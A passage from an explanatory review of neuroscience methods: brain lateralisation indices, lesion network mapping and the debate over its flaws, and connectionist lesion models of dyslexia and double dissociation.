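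When Karolis and colleagues arranged the maps by similarity, they found four axes: symbolic communication, perception and action, emotion, and decision-making. Each axis includes areas on both sides of the brain. The perception and action axis, for instance, includes left-sided areas for planning movements and right-sided areas for spatial attention. The axes depend on what experimenters have chosen to study. Of the 300 most relevant studies for "emotion", 36 per cent used pictures of faces, which tend to activate the right hemisphere more. Karolis and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the main area for recognising faces did not drive the emotion axis.

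The fibre data came from diffusion MRI scans of 163 people, which track the movement of water along nerve fibres. These scans traced the corpus callosum, the main bundle joining the hemispheres. In one theory, lateralisation spares the brain slow communication between hemispheres, so lateralised regions should have weaker connections through the callosum. In another, lateralisation comes from each hemisphere suppressing the other, so those connections should be stronger.

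The results favour the first theory, though not on every measure. The parts of the callosum serving lateralised regions had a lower axonal water fraction, a measure of the fibres' fine structure. Lateralised and non-lateralised regions did not differ as groups on a second measure, the proportion of the 163 people in whom the scan could trace a connection from a given place to the callosum. But among the lateralised regions, this proportion was lower where one side was more dominant, with a correlation of −0.81 in the left hemisphere and −0.69 in the right. After Karolis and colleagues allowed for the average activity of the two sides, the correlations were −0.79 and −0.85.

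Those correlations are very high partly because grouping voxels into bins before correlating them smooths out much of the scatter. Individual voxels probably follow the trend less closely. The measure also reflects how consistently a connection appears across people, which isn't the same as its strength in any one person.

Gotts and colleagues found that right-hemisphere attention regions interact strongly with both sides, whereas Karolis and colleagues found that the more dominant a right-hemisphere region is, the less often a callosal connection shows up. These findings are in some tension, but both can be true, since two regions may be correlated through an indirect route or a shared input. Functional connectivity and a map of the fibres are therefore poor substitutes for each other. The trend Karolis and colleagues found also can't help with two equally active homologues, because neither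 is dominant.

### Finding a patient's language side at rest

A resting-state index would be useful before epilepsy surgery because patients who cannot manage a language task can still be scanned at rest. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested one on 36 patients whose seizures began in the left hemisphere (*Application value of resting-state fMRI in preoperative lateralization of language areas*, 2026). They placed six starting points in the language areas on the left and six at matching positions on the right. For each side, they counted the voxels in that hemisphere that correlated strongly with its starting points, then put the two counts into the standard laterality index. The result compares connections within the left hemisphere (LL) with those within the right (RR) and ignores connections between the hemispheres.

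The index agreed with the reference standard in 83.3 per cent of patients, which is close to the agreement between task fMRI and the Wada test. However, the reference standard here was two clinicians' visual reading of maps from the same resting scans, so if the scans were misleading, both methods could be wrong. The clinicians judged 25 of the 36 patients to be right-dominant or bilateral, so assigning every patient to that group would have produced 69 per cent agreement. The index identified seven of the 11 patients they judged left-dominant.

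The results for the healthy volunteers are more worrying. All 45 were right-handed, but the index classed only 17 (38 per cent) as left-dominant, far fewer than expected from Voets and colleagues' estimate for right-handers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the volunteers, mostly medical staff, may really have unusual language organisation, or that resting scans pick up slight bilateral connectivity that the Wada test does not. The second explanation is more plausible, but if it is right, a "bilateral" result is little help in determining which side the patient needs for language.

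The study had some independent evidence from electrical stimulation. Stimulating the left Broca's area disrupted language in four of six patients. Clinicians had read the maps of three of those four as bilateral in that area, so Voets and colleagues' warning about bilateral results applies here too. The maps agreed better with the evidence for Wernicke's area. Six patients whose maps showed right-sided or bilateral dominance there had part of the left Wernicke's area removed, and none developed a language problem.

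The threshold matters as much here as it does for activity. Wang and colleagues tried five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.98. Below 0.7 the index shifted towards bilateral, and above 0.95 some people had too few connected voxels to calculate it. They chose 0.9, where the index was most stable and agreed best with the clinicians' reading. Choosing a threshold for its agreement with the reference standard tends to inflate the final agreement figure, so the method needs testing on new patients with the threshold fixed in advance.

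Liu and colleagues had a similar problem in 19 healthy older people. Their values leaned significantly to the left only in the highest of four bands, where the index was at least 0.8 in absolute value. They acknowledge that the bands are somewhat arbitrary. The average values they report for the top band are also above 1, which is impossible under the printed formula, so they must have calculated the index differently.

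How researchers clean the data can also affect the asymmetry they measure. In *Unmasking Language Lateralization in Human Brain Intrinsic Activity*, McAvoy, Mitra and colleagues note that resting-state studies have found surprisingly little asymmetry, and look for it in the global signal, the whole-brain average that researchers often remove. Wang, Hu and colleagues removed this signal before calculating their index, as did Liu and colleagues. If the signal contains some of the asymmetry, removing it may have shifted participants' scores towards "bilateral".

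### Correlation without direction

*Arousal modulates functional connectivity through structured and hemispherically asymmetric community architecture* (Kong, Li and Gong, 2026) reports a pattern in real brains much like the one in the invented example. The researchers scanned people while tracking pupil size, which varies with alertness, and sorted the brain's connections into seven groups according to how their strength changed with pupil size. They then calculated the share of each region's connections that belonged to each group, and applied the two indices to those shares. Segregation leaned left in four of the seven groups, while integration showed no bias to either side in any group. The average effect of alertness on connection strength was nearly the same on both sides, so comparing averages would have missed the asymmetry.

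The data don't support Kong and colleagues' description of the left hemisphere as a "sink" on which signals converge, because a correlation has no direction. A high RL shows only that the right region and the left hemisphere vary together. The right could be influencing the left, the left could be influencing the right, or a third region could be driving both. The study's results also suggest that an index might change if the patient became drowsy during the scan, which would make it a less reliable measure of how that person's brain is organised.

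Cases where a connection is missing offer somewhat better evidence of cause. Persichetti and colleagues point out that people born without a corpus callosum also have difficulties with language and social communication, which fits the team's finding that weaker links between the hemispheres went with poorer verbal ability in autism. But a brain that developed without a callosum may differ in many other ways.

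The link between segregation and vocabulary has the same ambiguity. A left hemisphere that already interacts mostly with itself may be better suited to language, or years of using language may make it that way. Gotts suggested scanning infants to find out which comes first, since resting-state fMRI doesn't require them to perform a task.

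## Lesion network mapping: tracing one symptom to scattered lesions

Damage to different parts of the brain can cause the same symptom. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched medical case reports for people who became aggressive after a brain injury, and found 61 with a published image of the lesion. Twenty-three had damage in the frontal lobe and 22 in the temporal lobe, but no single region was damaged in a majority of cases, so Broca's approach of looking for where the damage overlaps doesn't work for a group like this.

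*Lesion network mapping for symptom localization* (Joutsa, Corp and Fox, 2022) reviews a method that combines the locations of patients' lesions with functional connectivity to see whether scattered lesions that cause the same symptom are connected to the same regions. More than 200 papers have used the method since 2015, and at least seven clinical trials rely on it. A January 2026 critique argued that it produces much the same map whatever the symptom.

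### Comparing patients voxel by voxel

The older method, voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, automates Broca's reasoning. Researchers outline each patient's lesion on a scan and fit the scan to a standard brain, so that each voxel corresponds to the same place in every patient. At each voxel, they compare the symptom scores of patients with and without damage there. They can only do this where enough patients have damage. *Network‐level disconnectivity tracks poststroke depressive symptom improvement*, for instance, left out voxels where fewer than 10 per cent of participants had a lesion.

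Strokes bias the comparison because when an artery blocks, the tissue it supplies tends to die together. Suppose that naming objects depends on region A, and that the 20 of 100 patients with damage there are the only ones who have trouble naming. Region B plays no part in naming, but the same artery supplies it, so 18 of those 20 patients have damage there too, along with four others. Of the 22 patients with damage to B, 18 (82 per cent) have trouble naming, compared with two of the other 78 (3 per cent). B therefore looks essential to naming, and adding more patients with the same kind of stroke would make this false conclusion look more certain.

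*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tested lesion inference methods on models in which each region's contribution was known. Methods that analyze one region at a time wrongly identified several regions even when only one mattered, and correcting for lesion size did not solve the problem. Methods that analyze all the regions together were more accurate. *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* describes a newer method of this type that searches for the set of regions whose combined damage best predicts a patient's score.

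The cause of a symptom may lie outside the lesion. In diaschisis, an intact region becomes less active because damage elsewhere has deprived it of input. In disconnection, a lesion cuts the fibres between two healthy regions, as in Wernicke's account of conduction aphasia. The paper that introduced lesion network mapping, *Network localization of neurological symptoms from focal brain lesions* (2015), gives these distant effects as a reason to look beyond the places where lesions overlap. Distant regions can also become more active. idw's *Studie* (2026) describes an experiment in which disturbing a language region slowed responses while activity rose in control regions further away.

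### How lesion network mapping works

Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, divide the procedure into three steps:

1. **Place each lesion in a standard brain.** This shows which voxels the lesion covers.
2. **Look up the connectivity of those voxels in healthy people.** The software uses resting scans of, typically, 1,000 volunteers. In each volunteer it averages the signal over the voxels and correlates that average with the signal in every other voxel. It then combines the volunteers' results into one map of t-values for the lesion. Researchers may keep only the strong connections, such as those with a t-value above 7 or below −7.
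3. **Combine the maps of all the patients.** Researchers average the maps, or count how many of the lesions have a strong connection to each voxel. They might include a voxel in the network if at least 75 per cent do.

A symptom-weighted variant changes the last step. At each voxel, researchers correlate the connectivity of the patients' lesions with the severity of their symptoms. About 16 per cent of the studies that van den Heuvel and colleagues reviewed used this variant.

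The method uses scans of healthy volunteers because hardly anyone has a scan from before their injury. The map therefore shows what the damaged tissue is normally connected to. It contains no measurements of regions of the patient's brain far from the lesion, so it can't show whether diaschisis took place.

Miller and colleagues applied the method to their 61 cases of aggression, tracing the lesions by hand from the published images. Forty-two of the lesions had strong positive connectivity with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe), nearby regions, and part of the hippocampus. These connections were significantly stronger than those of 716 lesions that had caused 22 other syndromes.

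The patients' maps were less alike than in several earlier studies, however, with an average correlation of only 0.24 between one map and another. Miller and colleagues therefore used software to group the maps by similarity. In one group, of 14 lesions, 90 per cent were connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. In the other, of 47, 80 per cent were connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The average correlation rose to 0.53 in the smaller group and 0.35 in the larger. They suggest that damage affects motivation in the smaller group and self-control in the larger. But sorting maps by similarity will produce groups of similar maps whatever caused the symptom, and each group is then more likely to differ from the control lesions, so the two networks need testing in new patients.

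### A sum of rows from one matrix

The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* recounts how Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, noticed the problem in December 2024. He was trying out the method on psychosis and saw that the published network for psychosis looked like the ones for addiction and depression. He and his colleagues then showed that the whole procedure reduces to one line:

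LNM = Σ(M × C)

M is a table with a row for each patient and a column for each brain region. Each row has a 1 for the damaged region and 0s elsewhere, or fractions that add up to 1 if the lesion covers several regions. C is a square table of the average correlation between each pair of regions in the healthy volunteers. Multiplying M by C picks out the rows of C that match the patients' lesions, and Σ adds those rows together. For 50 lesions, this shortcut reduced the computing time from at least ten hours to under ten seconds. Its maps correlated with those from the full software at 0.96 on average.

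C is the same in every study that uses the same volunteers, so only M contains information about the disorder. The table shows why that matters, using an invented brain with three regions. It leaves out each region's correlation with itself, an omission that makes little difference when there are 1,000 regions.

| C | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
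| Z | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

If three patients have one lesion each, in X, Y and Z, then M picks out every row once. Adding the rows gives 1.1 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.6 for Z, which are the totals in the last column. The map shows how well connected each region is and nothing about the disorder. Other sets of patients give the following maps:

| Patients' lesions | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder 1: X, Y, Y, Z | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
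| Disorder 2: X, Y, Z, Z | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Disorder 3: Y, Z | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

X scores highest each time, but it would score highly for almost any scattered lesions. In disorder 3, no patient has damage at X, so a researcher might wrongly think the method had found a hidden centre for the symptom.

The exception is a disorder whose lesions are all in one place. If every patient had damage in X, the map would be a multiple of row X (0, 0.6, 0.5), which doesn't resemble the totals. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found something like this for amnesia. About half the lesions were in the thalamus, and the map had a correlation of only 0.12 with total connectivity. The map still closely matched the sum of the rows for the damaged regions, which is what the method is meant to produce, though they count this against it. The problem arises when lesions are widely scattered, which is when researchers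 most want to use the method. In simulations, maps from ten scattered lesions had correlations above 0.44 with total connectivity. With 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for a study, the correlations were above 0.62.

### Similar maps for unrelated disorders

Van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalysed 102 maps from 72 studies to see how far this affected published work. Parts of the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74 per cent of the maps. The maps for amnesia and psychosis correlated at 0.80. The map for the risk of post-traumatic stress disorder correlated at 0.73 with one for cognitive decline after deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease. Maps for addiction, migraine, stuttering and disrupted agency (the feeling that someone else controls one's movements) had correlations between 0.62 and 0.89.

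The average correlation across all the maps was 0.40, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. That is a good deal of overlap for unrelated conditions, but far from the "nearly identical" maps in The Transmitter's account. Ignoring the sign also counts two opposite maps as similar. Van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that opposite maps are predictable too, because nearly half of the correlations in the volunteers' matrix are negative.

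The results with random lesions are more damaging. The researchers moved the lesions behind the map for disrupted agency to random places on the cortex, 1,000 times. The new maps had a median correlation of 0.75 with the original. Completely random locations gave 0.84. In another test, 100 lesions from patients with a mixture of symptoms produced a map that had a correlation of 0.93 with the addiction map.

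They also shuffled the connections between regions while keeping each region's number of connections the same. The maps for neglect, addiction, disrupted agency and autism still correlated with the originals at 0.66 to 0.94. So these maps depend mostly on how many connections each region has, and much less on which regions those connections lead to.

Random lesions also produce the shared map, so its repeated appearance in studies of different disorders is not evidence that those disorders share a network. But Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, thinks there may be something interesting about the map.

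### Specificity tests and symptom scores

Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports how Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox at Harvard replied. Fox helped develop the method, and Siddiqi has co-authored more than 30 papers that used it. Siddiqi says they already address the overlap with specificity tests, and that van den Heuvel's team did not apply them. These tests compare the connectivity of lesions that cause one symptom with that of lesions that cause others, as Miller and colleagues did with their 716 control lesions. Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their data and concluded that their results were specific to each condition. Fox accepts that they had never published clear instructions for the analysis, and that readers could easily miss the importance of these tests.

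The three-region example shows why the tests can help. Subtracting the map for disorder 2 from the map for disorder 1 gives 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. The rows that the two groups share cancel out, leaving row Y minus row Z, where their lesions differ. A large, mixed set of control lesions reproduces total connectivity, so the test compares a map with total connectivity instead of with zero. Van den Heuvel and colleagues raise this as an objection, but the comparison is useful because total connectivity is what needs to be removed from the map.

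More seriously, their simulations showed that the usual tests are easy to pass. They used sets of artificial lesions unrelated to any symptom and measured the overlap between lesions on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). At an average overlap of 0.16, 64 per cent of the sets produced a "significant" network, and above 0.25 nearly all did. Passing the tests may therefore show only that the lesions cluster somewhat. Lesions can cluster because they cause the symptom, but also because strokes follow arteries or because doctors tend to publish certain kinds of cases. Aaron Boes, another of the method's developers, told The Transmitter that well-matched comparison groups address the problem. Such groups would help rule out the effect of arteries if both groups had the same kinds of stroke and only one had the symptom.

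The critique applies only partly to the symptom-weighted variant, for the same reason as with the specificity tests. Researchers standardise the symptom scores to average zero, which gives milder cases negative weights. If a patient with a lesion in Y scores +1 and one with a lesion in Z scores −1, the result is again row Y minus row Z, so total connectivity no longer dominates through simple addition.

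Van den Heuvel and colleagues reply that the weighted maps are still limited to a few broad patterns in C. Nine general properties of the matrix, such as the connectivity of its main modules, accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in weighted maps and 93 per cent in ordinary ones. They conclude that the maps contain no substantive information about the disorders. This doesn't follow, because maps can combine the same nine patterns in different proportions, much as a screen makes many colours from red, green and blue. Bijsterbosch and her colleagues provide better evidence against the weighted variant in separate work, which found that its maps for unrelated conditions also look alike. František Váša of King's College London, who has not used the method in his own research, thinks the truth is "somewhere in between" the two positions.

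Evidence from outside the matrix would help settle the matter. Boes says lesion network maps often improve his laboratory's predictions of symptoms in new patients, while Váša points to a 2020 study in which the method could not predict deficits after stroke. *Lesion-related epilepsy maps to a common brain network* checked its network against treatment outcomes. In 30 patients with electrodes in the thalamus, seizure control tended to be better when the stimulation site had stronger connections to the network (r = 0.63). Total connectivity alone can't explain this, since the treatment outcomes don't come from the matrix. But connectivity varies with the electrode's position in the thalamus, and position might affect seizure control for some other reason. Fox considers clinical trials the most important test. A successful trial would justify using a target, but it would have to compare that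 target with others to show that the map had found a better one.

### Random lesions as a control

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, build the random-lesion comparison into the method. They move each lesion to a random place in the brain, preserving its size and shape and how much the lesions overlap with one another. They repeat this 10,000 times, make a map each time, and keep only the voxels where the real map exceeds what random placement would produce. The threshold is therefore higher for a well-connected region such as the insula than for a poorly connected one. A single threshold of 75 per cent for the whole brain favours the insula and can miss real effects elsewhere.

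Three of the four sets of patient data tested this way still produced a network. The network for 40 lesions that caused visual deficits covered the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. The network for 43 lesions that caused amnesia included the hippocampus, and the one for data from 20 people who stutter was mainly in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. No network remained for migraine, for 100 lesions from a mixture of disorders, or for 100 artificial lesions. The migraine result is weak evidence that no network exists, because the data consisted of only 11 places where people with migraine have less grey matter.

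Van den Heuvel and colleagues had also tried random lesions as a control, and 70 of the 78 maps they could test did not differ significantly from chance. They doubt that this control can rescue the method, because random lesions produce such similar maps that a map from real lesions is unlikely to stand out. Luca Cocchi, one of the team, told The Transmitter that the method "is probably not salvageable". Cui and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic. But the amnesia map, one of their successes, was already unusual in how little it resembled total connectivity. Some published maps probably contain information about a disorder, but many others may not.

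Any method that turns damage into a network needs a comparison with random damage, because the wiring diagram alone may produce an orderly map that agrees with earlier maps. The random damage should match the real damage in size and clustering. The same applies when researchers delete parts of an artificial network. Some studies of patients now use both random and clinical controls. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compared 21 lesions that caused bodily symptoms with 97 that caused other symptoms, and with networks derived from random points.

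Even if a network survives the comparison, that doesn't show that it causes the symptom. For visual deficits, the map identified the visual cortex, which ordinary lesion mapping would probably have identified too. In their review *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, Tsukazaki, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) add that correlations cannot show which part of a network produces a symptom, or whether a treatment should excite or suppress that part. They propose answering these questions in animals by switching particular regions, cells and pathways on or off and observing the effects on behaviour and the rest of the brain.

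## Reading networks that show double dissociations without modules

Researchers who damage an artificial network can also look inside it, so they can check whether the usual inference from damage to function is correct. In the early 1990s, a few psychologists and computer scientists did this with small networks that read words. Damage in one place made a network worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, and severe damage in another place made it worse at concrete words than at abstract ones. Neuropsychologists would normally explain such a double dissociation by two modules, meaning separate components with separate jobs, but this network had no module for either kind of word.

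### The same errors from many lesions

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, sometimes misread a word as another with a similar meaning, such as reading RIVER as "ocean". Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals", and mixed errors, such as reading SHIRT as "skirt". Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, note that most earlier explanations of this combination required damage at several points on the route from print to meaning.

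In 1991 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed that a single lesion is enough in a network. They trained it to produce the meanings of 40 short words from five categories, such as animals and foods. It had four groups of units:

- 28 letter units, each for one letter in one position
- 40 intermediate units
- 68 meaning units, each for a feature such as "has legs" or "found on farms"
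- 60 clean-up units, which receive input from the meaning units and send output back to them

Hinton and Shallice included a random quarter of the possible connections between groups, about 3,300. The direct pathway, from letters through the intermediate units to meanings, produces a rough first pattern of features. The clean-up pathway then corrects it over several steps, using combinations of features. For example, "green" and "found in woods" together imply "living", but neither implies it alone.

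Training makes each word's meaning an attractor, a stable pattern towards which similar patterns move. The set of starting patterns that end up at one attractor is its basin. CAT and COT differ by one letter, so they tend to produce similar starting patterns, but they have very different meanings. The network can tell them apart if their starting patterns fall on opposite sides of a boundary between basins. Damage shifts the boundaries, so CAT may end up at the meaning of "cot", or at the meaning of "dog", which is similar to that of "cat".

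Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights. They counted a word as the network's response if its meaning closely matched the final pattern and no other word matched nearly as well, and otherwise recorded no response. If the wrong answers had been random words from the list, about 30 per cent would have been purely visual errors, 12 per cent purely semantic and 6 per cent mixed. With one exception, every type of lesion produced all three kinds of error at rates above chance. Damage near the letters led to more visual errors and damage near the meanings to more semantic ones, but damage almost anywhere produced a mixture, so the type of error is a poor guide to where the damage is.

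One lesion, which damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, had a more selective effect. The network then read 75 per cent of food words correctly, but no more than 34 per cent of the words in any other category. In a patient, this might have looked like evidence for a food module. But the same lesion had no such effect in a second copy of the network, trained from different random starting weights.

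Plaut and Shallice then tried five other arrangements of units and a different training method. The damaged networks nearly always produced the same mixture of errors, provided attractors were still working after the damaged point. Healthy people also make both visual and semantic errors when they try to recognise degraded words, and *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* explains these by attractors too. The networks match patients less closely in other respects. When patients fail to read a word correctly, they often say a wrong one (in a median of 59 per cent of failures across seven patients), whereas the damaged networks mostly gave no response. Three patients also made semantic errors without purely visual ones, and Plaut and Shallice admit that they have no fully satisfactory explanation for this pattern.

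### Concrete and abstract words

Most people with deep dyslexia read concrete words better than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice knew of one patient, CAV, with the opposite pattern, who read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. Some neuropsychologists, including Shallice in earlier work, had concluded that the brain keeps the meanings of concrete and abstract words in separate places.

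To test another explanation, Plaut and Shallice trained a network on 20 pairs of words that differed by one letter, such as ROPE and ROLE. The network had 98 meaning units. The researchers gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7, because people find it easier to make statements about a rope than a role. The network had ten intermediate units and ten clean-up units between print and meaning, and its second half turned meanings into sounds. The researchers removed random connections from one place at a time, repeating each lesion 50 times. The table gives some of the average scores.

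| Connections removed | Share removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 53% | 25% |
| Intermediate units to meanings | 10% | 55% | 27% |
| Meanings to clean-up units | 20% | 79% | 79% |
| Meanings to clean-up units | 70% | 28% | 43% |
| Clean-up units to meanings | 70% | 12% | 22% |

In the first two rows, damage to the direct pathway impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. In the last two, severe damage to the clean-up pathway had the opposite effect, though by a smaller margin.

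Both pathways took part in reading both kinds of word. The difference arose because abstract words have few features, so the clean-up units had little information to use. In the undamaged network, most clean-up units were close to 0 or 1 for concrete words, but many were near 0.5 for abstract words. When the direct pathway was damaged, the clean-up units could still correct many concrete words. When the clean-up pathway was badly damaged, the network lost the correction it needed for concrete words, but the direct pathway could still read many abstract words without it.

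Based on this explanation, Plaut and Shallice had expected abstract words to be better organised by meaning than concrete ones before the clean-up units acted, but they found the opposite. They also set the numbers of features by hand, so the simulation shows only that CAV's pattern could arise without separate stores. CAV made almost no semantic errors, which the model does not predict.

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes how David Plaut used the network in a 1995 paper, "Double Dissociation Without Modularity". *Commentary on Thomas* points out that, by standard neuropsychological reasoning, the same results would have counted as evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

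### Where the inference goes wrong

That reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One patient reads concrete words much better than abstract ones, and another does the reverse.
2. Damage has only local effects, so the undamaged parts go on working as before.
3. Therefore, there is one module for concrete words and another for abstract words.

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls the second premise the locality assumption and argues that it is probably false in general. Farah thinks the brain's parts interact, so damage to one can change what the others do. The assumption would make sense if each module worked without access to what the others were doing.

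In Plaut and Shallice's one-way networks, damage between meaning and sound cannot affect the meaning units, so the network still produces the right meaning for every word it mispronounces. They also built a more interactive network, in which later stages influence earlier ones. After damage to its output stage, it produced the right meaning for only 62 per cent of the words it misread. A researcher who assumed locality might conclude that the lesion had also hit the meaning units.

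Farah's argument rests on three disorders, which affect face recognition, shifting visual attention away from a location, and knowledge of living things. Farah and McClelland report two patients with the third disorder. JBR identified 90 per cent of pictures of non-living things but only 6 per cent of pictures of living ones, while SBY identified 75 per cent of the non-living things and none of the living ones. JBR could define a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but answered "don't know" for a parrot. A loss of visual knowledge could explain these failures without the more obvious assumption that the brain has a separate store of knowledge about living things. People may know living things mainly by how they look, and this visual knowledge may help them to retrieve other facts. Losing it could then make those other facts hard to retrieve.

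Farah still thinks that researchers can learn about the normal mind from damage, as long as they assume an interactive system. The commentary *local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) argues that giving up locality doesn't mean accepting that every representation is distributed.

It is less clear that the concrete and abstract words count against locality. When Plaut and Shallice cut connections in the direct pathway, the clean-up units received different input, but every weight in the clean-up pathway stayed the same. Whether those units went on "working as before" depends on whether the weights or the input matters. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked Farah a similar question about her models.

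Even if the damage counts as local, the conclusion also requires that the system divide its work the way the researcher's tests do, with one part for each kind of word. The network's two pathways had different jobs, but neither job was reading abstract words or reading concrete words. Plaut distinguished these two assumptions in the title of a 1994 commentary, *Parallel distributed-processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*.

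### What survives of the inference

Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, argues that a counterexample like this defeats the inference only if neuropsychologists treat it as a proof. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, called a double dissociation "conclusive proof" that functions are specific to particular areas, but Davies says that in practice researchers look for the best explanation of all their evidence. Separate modules may still be the best explanation in a given case, though researchers now have other explanations to consider from work on networks.

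Shallice had set out conditions for the inference in 1988, three years before he and Hinton published their network. One, as Bullinaria explains, is that each patient must do better than the other on one of the tasks, since otherwise they could have lost different amounts of a single resource. The networks in the first and last rows of the table fail this condition. The first reads concrete words better than abstract ones and the last does the reverse, but the first scores higher than the last on both (53 against 12 per cent for concrete words, and 25 against 22 for abstract). The networks in the first and fourth rows meet the condition, since the first is better on concrete words (53 against 28) and the fourth on abstract words (43 against 25). PW and CAV also meet it.

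This condition correctly rules out a single resource in the network, because there are two pathways with different roles, but it can't show what those roles are. Shallice listed several systems without modules that can produce double dissociations. In the visual cortex, for instance, damage in two places can cause blindness in two different parts of the visual field, although the cortex forms a continuous map with no natural boundary between the two places.

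Shallice doubted in 1988 that two lesions within a properly distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater tested this in 1995 with networks that learned some items that followed a rule and others that broke it. In small networks, damage sometimes impaired performance more on the regular items and sometimes more on the irregular ones. As they made the networks larger, these double dissociations became single ones, and damage always impaired performance more on the irregular items.

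Regular items withstand damage better because training on one helps the network learn the others. In Bullinaria's model of reading aloud, practice on "dint" improves performance on "tint", while practice on "pint" worsens it. But a small network can still lose a regular item if one unit has enough influence on the answer, in which case that unit is almost a module. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding this may take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units the task needs.

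The same suspicion applies less to Plaut and Shallice's network. It had only ten units in each of its intermediate and clean-up groups, but its scores are averages over many lesions, and a second network with a different architecture gave similar results. Bullinaria also accepts the double dissociation. He attributes it to the different contributions of the two pathways and thinks the remaining disagreement is over whether to call them modules.

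Bullinaria later found an exception to the rule about large networks. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, showing it the irregular items about 30 times as often. Light damage mostly impaired performance on the regular items, and heavy damage mostly impaired performance on the irregular ones. By choosing how much to damage and whether to remove units or connections, he could produce a double dissociation in a single distributed system. This took careful balancing, but similar conditions may occur in real languages, where irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

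Chance and recovery can also make patients' results misleading. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were just the extremes of a bell curve of performance. Chance is a particular worry when only one patient shows one side of a double dissociation, as with CAV. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a reading network and then retrained it. The retraining turned small differences in performance between types of word into a strong dissociation. A patient tested months after a stroke may therefore show a pattern that comes partly from relearning.

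Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering the structure of the mind, although even a single dissociation can be hard to explain with a particular model. For PW and CAV, the more cautious conclusion is that reading involves at least two processes, and that concrete and abstract words depend on them to different degrees. If the number of features explains the difference between concrete and abstract words, as in Plaut and Shallice's model, then abstract words with unusually rich meanings should survive damage to the direct pathway about as well as concrete words do. Such words may be hard to find, because how easily people can make statements about a word correlates at 0.88 with how easily they can picture its meaning.

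## A two-hemisphere network that learns to repeat words

The two pathways in Plaut and Shallice's reading network had different functions, but damage can also mislead when two pathways share a function and one is larger, because losing the smaller one may have no lasting effect. *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants* (Chang and Lambon Ralph, 2020) uses such a network to explain a conflict in the evidence about language. Scans of healthy people often show activity on both sides of the brain during speech, though usually more on the left, whereas lasting aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) mostly follows damage to the left. Chang and Lambon Ralph chose how much of the network to put on each side, so they could compare the true division with a laterality index and with the effects of lesions.

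### Two pathways for one task

The network's only task is to repeat words. Each word consists of a consonant, a vowel and another consonant, and each sound is a pattern over 25 phonetic features. The network receives the sounds one at a time over three time steps, then has to produce them in the same order over the next three. Two parallel pathways, called left and right, connect the input to a shared output. Each pathway has two hidden layers, and the first keeps a copy of its own previous activity, which serves as a short-term memory. In the main version, the pathways have no connections to each other.

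Chang and Lambon Ralph trained the network on 100 common words and 100 rare ones, presenting the common ones more often. After 300,000 presentations it repeated more than 98 per cent of the words correctly. It also correctly repeated more than 96 per cent of a set of nonwords that were not in the training, each made by changing one sound in a real word. The researchers trained 20 copies from different random starting weights to stand in for different people.

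Each layer had 90 units in total, which the researchers divided between the pathways in five ways, from 15 on the left and 75 on the right to 75 on the left and 15 on the right. The division made no significant difference to how accurately the network repeated words, so it could not be inferred from accuracy.

To measure lateralisation, they cut the input to one pathway and recorded the output the other produced, much as the Wada test leaves one hemisphere to work without the other. They measured each pathway's contribution, which is how closely its output alone correlated with the whole network's output, and the average activity it caused in the output units, which they used as a stand-in for an fMRI signal. They turned each measurement into a laterality index and calculated the same index for the number of units. For example, a network with 60 units on the left and 30 on the right has a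 unit index of 30/90, or 0.33. Across the networks, the unit index correlated at 0.93 with the contribution index and at 0.92 with the output activation index.

The laterality index therefore worked well here, but under favourable conditions. The pathways differed only in size, and the researchers set that difference themselves. The left-to-right size ratio also ranged from 5:1 to 1:5, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. Most people's brains probably vary less. Chang and Lambon Ralph compare their result with a study that found a similar correlation in people, between the lateralisation of language activity and the asymmetry of the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects language areas. They acknowledge that other studies disagree about this link.

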